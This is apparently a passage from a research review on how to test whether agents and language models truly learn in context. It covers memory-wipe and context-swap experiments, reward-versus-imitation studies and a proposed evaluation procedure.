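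However, the version without a summary was trained separately, so it could differ from the main agent in other ways. The researchers also cleared the main agent's own summary every 32 steps without changing its weights. This removed the summary's benefit in all four test environments and in every training run.

In two of those environments, the agent then did even worse than the network trained without a summary. An agent that has always had a summary never learns to act without one, so some of the drop in performance probably comes from the unfamiliar situation. A memory wipe is easier to interpret if it happens at a point where the memory was also empty in training.

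### A high score that hardly rises

In MazeRunner, researchers can wipe an agent's memory between episodes. The agent has to reach three goals in order in a maze of 15 by 15 squares. Its controls are shuffled, and it sees only the distance to the nearest walls. In training, each trial had one episode, so every episode began with an empty memory. In the test, the researchers left each trained agent in one maze for 4,000 steps and started a new episode whenever it reached the third goal or ran out of time. They either kept its memory from episode to episode or wiped it before each new one. The table shows the average number of goals reached.

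| Agent's memory | Kept, first 500 steps | Kept, last 500 steps | Wiped, first 500 steps | Wiped, last 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten summary | 25.0 | 26.6 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Recurrent network | 17.6 | 19.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Growing summaries, as in Memo | 19.5 | 1.8 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| Full history | 8.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

The agent with the rewritten summary gained 1.6 goals over the run when it kept its memory. It still gained 0.8 when the researchers wiped its memory, which left it nothing from earlier episodes to learn from, so memory can account for only about 0.8 of the 1.6 goals. One possible reason for the gain without memory is that the first 500 steps always begin at the start of an episode, while the last 500 may begin just short of a goal.

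With its memory wiped, this agent still reached 83% of the goals it reached in the last 500 steps with its memory intact. Most of its score therefore comes from general skill at mazes and from what it works out within each episode, such as the controls. An agent with only those abilities would also score highly and hardly improve, so a high score that rises only slightly is weak evidence that an agent adapts across episodes.

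The gap between the two conditions is better evidence of adaptation than the change from the first 500 steps to the last 500, which misses early learning. Keeping the memory added 3.6 goals in the first 500 steps and 4.4 in the last 500. At three goals per episode, the 25 goals reached in the first 500 steps took about eight episodes, so the agent had learned much of what it could about the maze before the first measurement ended. The paper treats these comparisons as descriptive because it gives only averages for them, without error ranges.

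The agent with growing summaries collapsed when it kept its memory but did well without it. Someone who tested it only with its memory intact might have concluded that it had never learned to navigate unfamiliar mazes. The full-history agent declined in both cases, so accumulated memory cannot fully explain its decline.

### Giving the agent another task's memory

Wiping shows whether an agent needs its context. To find out what information the agent takes from it, the researchers replaced the summary partway through a Key-to-Door trial with one from a trial in a different room. In the next episode, the agent first went to the square where the key had been in the other room far more often than it did with its own summary or an empty one. It also reached fewer doors in the rest of the trial than an agent whose summary they had cleared once. After a similar swap in a card-counting task, the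 agent gave the counts for the other trial's cards until it next rewrote its summary. An agent repeating one stored answer would not have responded to the swaps this way.

Out-of-date memory can hurt performance in a similar way, even without a swap. When the key and door moved every 500 steps and the agent kept its memory, it found a door in only 34% of the new layouts. The version without a summary found one in 72%, but could not find its way back. Relying on context can therefore make an agent score badly if that context describes the wrong task.

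### Reward or imitation in language models

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) studied language models without training them to use several episodes. Each prompt contained earlier attempts at a problem and their rewards. The problems were short programming exercises, rewarded by the share of tests passed, and tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory that gives points for progress and large penalties for ruinous mistakes.

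If the models learn from reward, false rewards should make them perform worse. Kwon and colleagues had Qwen-3.5-9B build up a history of attempts with true, reversed, random or no rewards. All four versions beat the same model without any history, and by similar amounts. Each set had 40 problems, so the test could have missed small effects. On the MBPP programming exercises, the 95% interval for the advantage of true over random rewards runs from −4 to +10 percentage points of tests passed.

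They then changed the attempts themselves, with these average rewards:

| Attempts in the context | MBPP | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts at the same problem | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| History built up over episodes | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| That history with steps reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| That history with attempts spliced together | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Attempts at another problem | 0.122 | −43.0 |
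| Random valid actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Programs with their lines reordered helped as much as intact ones, even though reordering usually breaks a program. The model seems to pick out useful pieces without following their order. On MBPP, giving the model attempts at another problem halved the reward. On ScienceWorld, such attempts worked about as well as the model's own history, perhaps because ScienceWorld tasks share many actions. The comparison doesn't include an empty context, so it is unclear how much of the lost reward comes from losing useful examples and how much from the distraction of irrelevant ones.

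The researchers also measured imitation directly. Without any context, 16.3% of the model's programs had the same structure as one of ten stored attempts. When the model saw those attempts without their rewards, the share rose to 34.3%. When true rewards were added, the model repeated the best attempt 3.0% of the time instead of 1.8%, and the worst 2.5% of the time instead of 3.1%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt increased its repetition much more, from 3.0% to 13.2%. The model responds to reward but mostly imitates, which supports the objection that apparent learning may be copying.

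In a test with fixed attempts, the study paired six models with 60 problems, giving 360 pairs. True rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of the 147 pairs where the context helped. This figure is weaker evidence of insensitivity to reward than it looks, because the study counts a tie as insensitivity. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would have come first in about a third of the 147 pairs, or 49, by chance. Many scores must therefore have tied, possibly because the model passed every test whatever the rewards.

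Rewards also add little in programming exercises, because the problem statement already specifies what the program must do. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, found a larger effect in other tasks. They asked GPT-4.1 to make 24 from four numbers and gave it a reward after each of four steps, based on how likely it still was to succeed. The model did worse when they set every reward to zero. Rewards for each step show where an attempt went wrong, which a single reward for a whole program does not.

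A stronger model relied heavily on reward when it had no other guide. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a record of 24 earlier choices, each with a score, among four ways of collecting data. Swapping scores between choices changed about 81% of the model's decisions, while reordering the list with each choice still paired with its score changed none. In every test, the model picked the option with the highest average score.

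The effect persisted when the model could check the record. In a longer task, it ran three new experiments before submitting a final design, but swapping the scores in the record still cut the quality of that design from 0.618 to 0.359. Random search from the same false record reached 0.443. Xu and colleagues used a newer model than Kwon's team and a different kind of task, so either could explain why their results differ.

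Removing a language model's context to test whether the model uses it can also mislead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied web agents that carry written summaries of past experience. Deleting the summaries lowered the agents' success, which on its own would have suggested that they used what the summaries said. But replacing the summaries with irrelevant advice or strings of meaningless symbols had little effect. When the agents had full records of past attempts instead, irrelevant replacements seriously harmed performance in most tasks.

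### A procedure for testing an agent

These experiments suggest five steps:

1. **Compare training tasks with held-out tasks.** Memorised answers raise scores only on the training tasks.
2. **Plot success for each episode separately.** Subtracting the first score from the last, as Kirsch and colleagues did, hides how high a flat curve is. Total regret, which Lin and colleagues define as the reward an agent misses over a whole trial compared with the best policy, has a different weakness. It is low both for an agent that learns quickly and for one that never needed to learn.
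3. **Wipe the context before each episode, with the weights unchanged.** In the key search, this nearly triples the number of rooms the learner opens and makes no difference to the memoriser.
4. **Swap in the context from another held-out task, and record what the agent does as well as its score.** In the key search, a learner with another house's history usually opens a wrong room first and then searches the rest. It averages 5.5 rooms in that episode, the same as with no history, so only its first choice reveals the effect of the swap.
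5. **Vary the number of training tasks with the total number of training steps fixed.** More tasks then mean less practice on each, so it helps to repeat the largest run with more steps.

The table gives the results to expect from four kinds of policy.

| Policy | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Context wiped | Another held-out task's context | More training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | High from the first episode, flat | Low, flat | No change | No change | Training scores eventually fall |
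| Task identifier | Rises | Low, little rise | Loses its rise on training tasks | Acts as in the most similar training task | Rises more slowly on training tasks |
| Generalises at once | High, flat | High, flat | No change | No change | Held-out scores improve from the first episode |
| In-context learner | Rises | Rises | Loses its rise on all tasks | Acts on what the other task's history contains | The rise on held-out tasks appears or lasts longer |

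Real agents can combine these types. The MazeRunner agent, for example, owed most of its score to general skill and a smaller part to what it remembered of the maze. An agent can also adapt within its first episode, which makes it look as if it generalised immediately. To detect this, researchers have to wipe the agent's memory during the episode, as OpenAI's researchers did with the robot hand.

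It is hard to know which tasks are new to a language model. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) avoids this problem by changing the labels in a prompt's examples. A model that recognises a familiar task, such as judging whether film reviews are positive, can still do well when those labels are random. If arbitrary symbols replace the words "positive" and "negative", the model has to learn from the examples which word each symbol stands for.

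### When the tests mislead

Success rates near 100% leave little room to compare agents. In the T-shaped maze, every agent with a working memory reached the goal every time, so the scores could not show which memory was best. Wiping the context can still show whether an agent depends on it. The number of steps to the goal can also help, because it may keep falling after the success rate has levelled off, as it did in Duan and colleagues' mazes.

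Held-out tasks may also be too similar to the training tasks. The test layouts in Key-to-Door did not occur in training, but an eight-by-eight room has only 4,032 ways of placing a key and a door on different squares. If the program drew layouts at random for the 16,000 trials in its eight million training steps, about 98% of those placements came up in training, though sometimes with a different starting square. An agent that had learned to choose from a list of familiar placements could therefore pass the test. Using a larger room, or reserving some key squares for testing, would make the test stricter.

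Too little training also produces a flat curve, as in ReLIC's early results. On Key-to-Door, the agent with the rewritten summary needed between 4.4 and 5.2 million steps to average 20 doors per trial, while the other agents that learned the task needed at most 3.6 million. At four million steps its memory would have looked inferior, but it later caught up and did best in the longest trials. Scores on the training tasks can distinguish an undertrained agent from a memoriser. In-context learning can also fade as training continues, so researchers should repeat the tests at several points.
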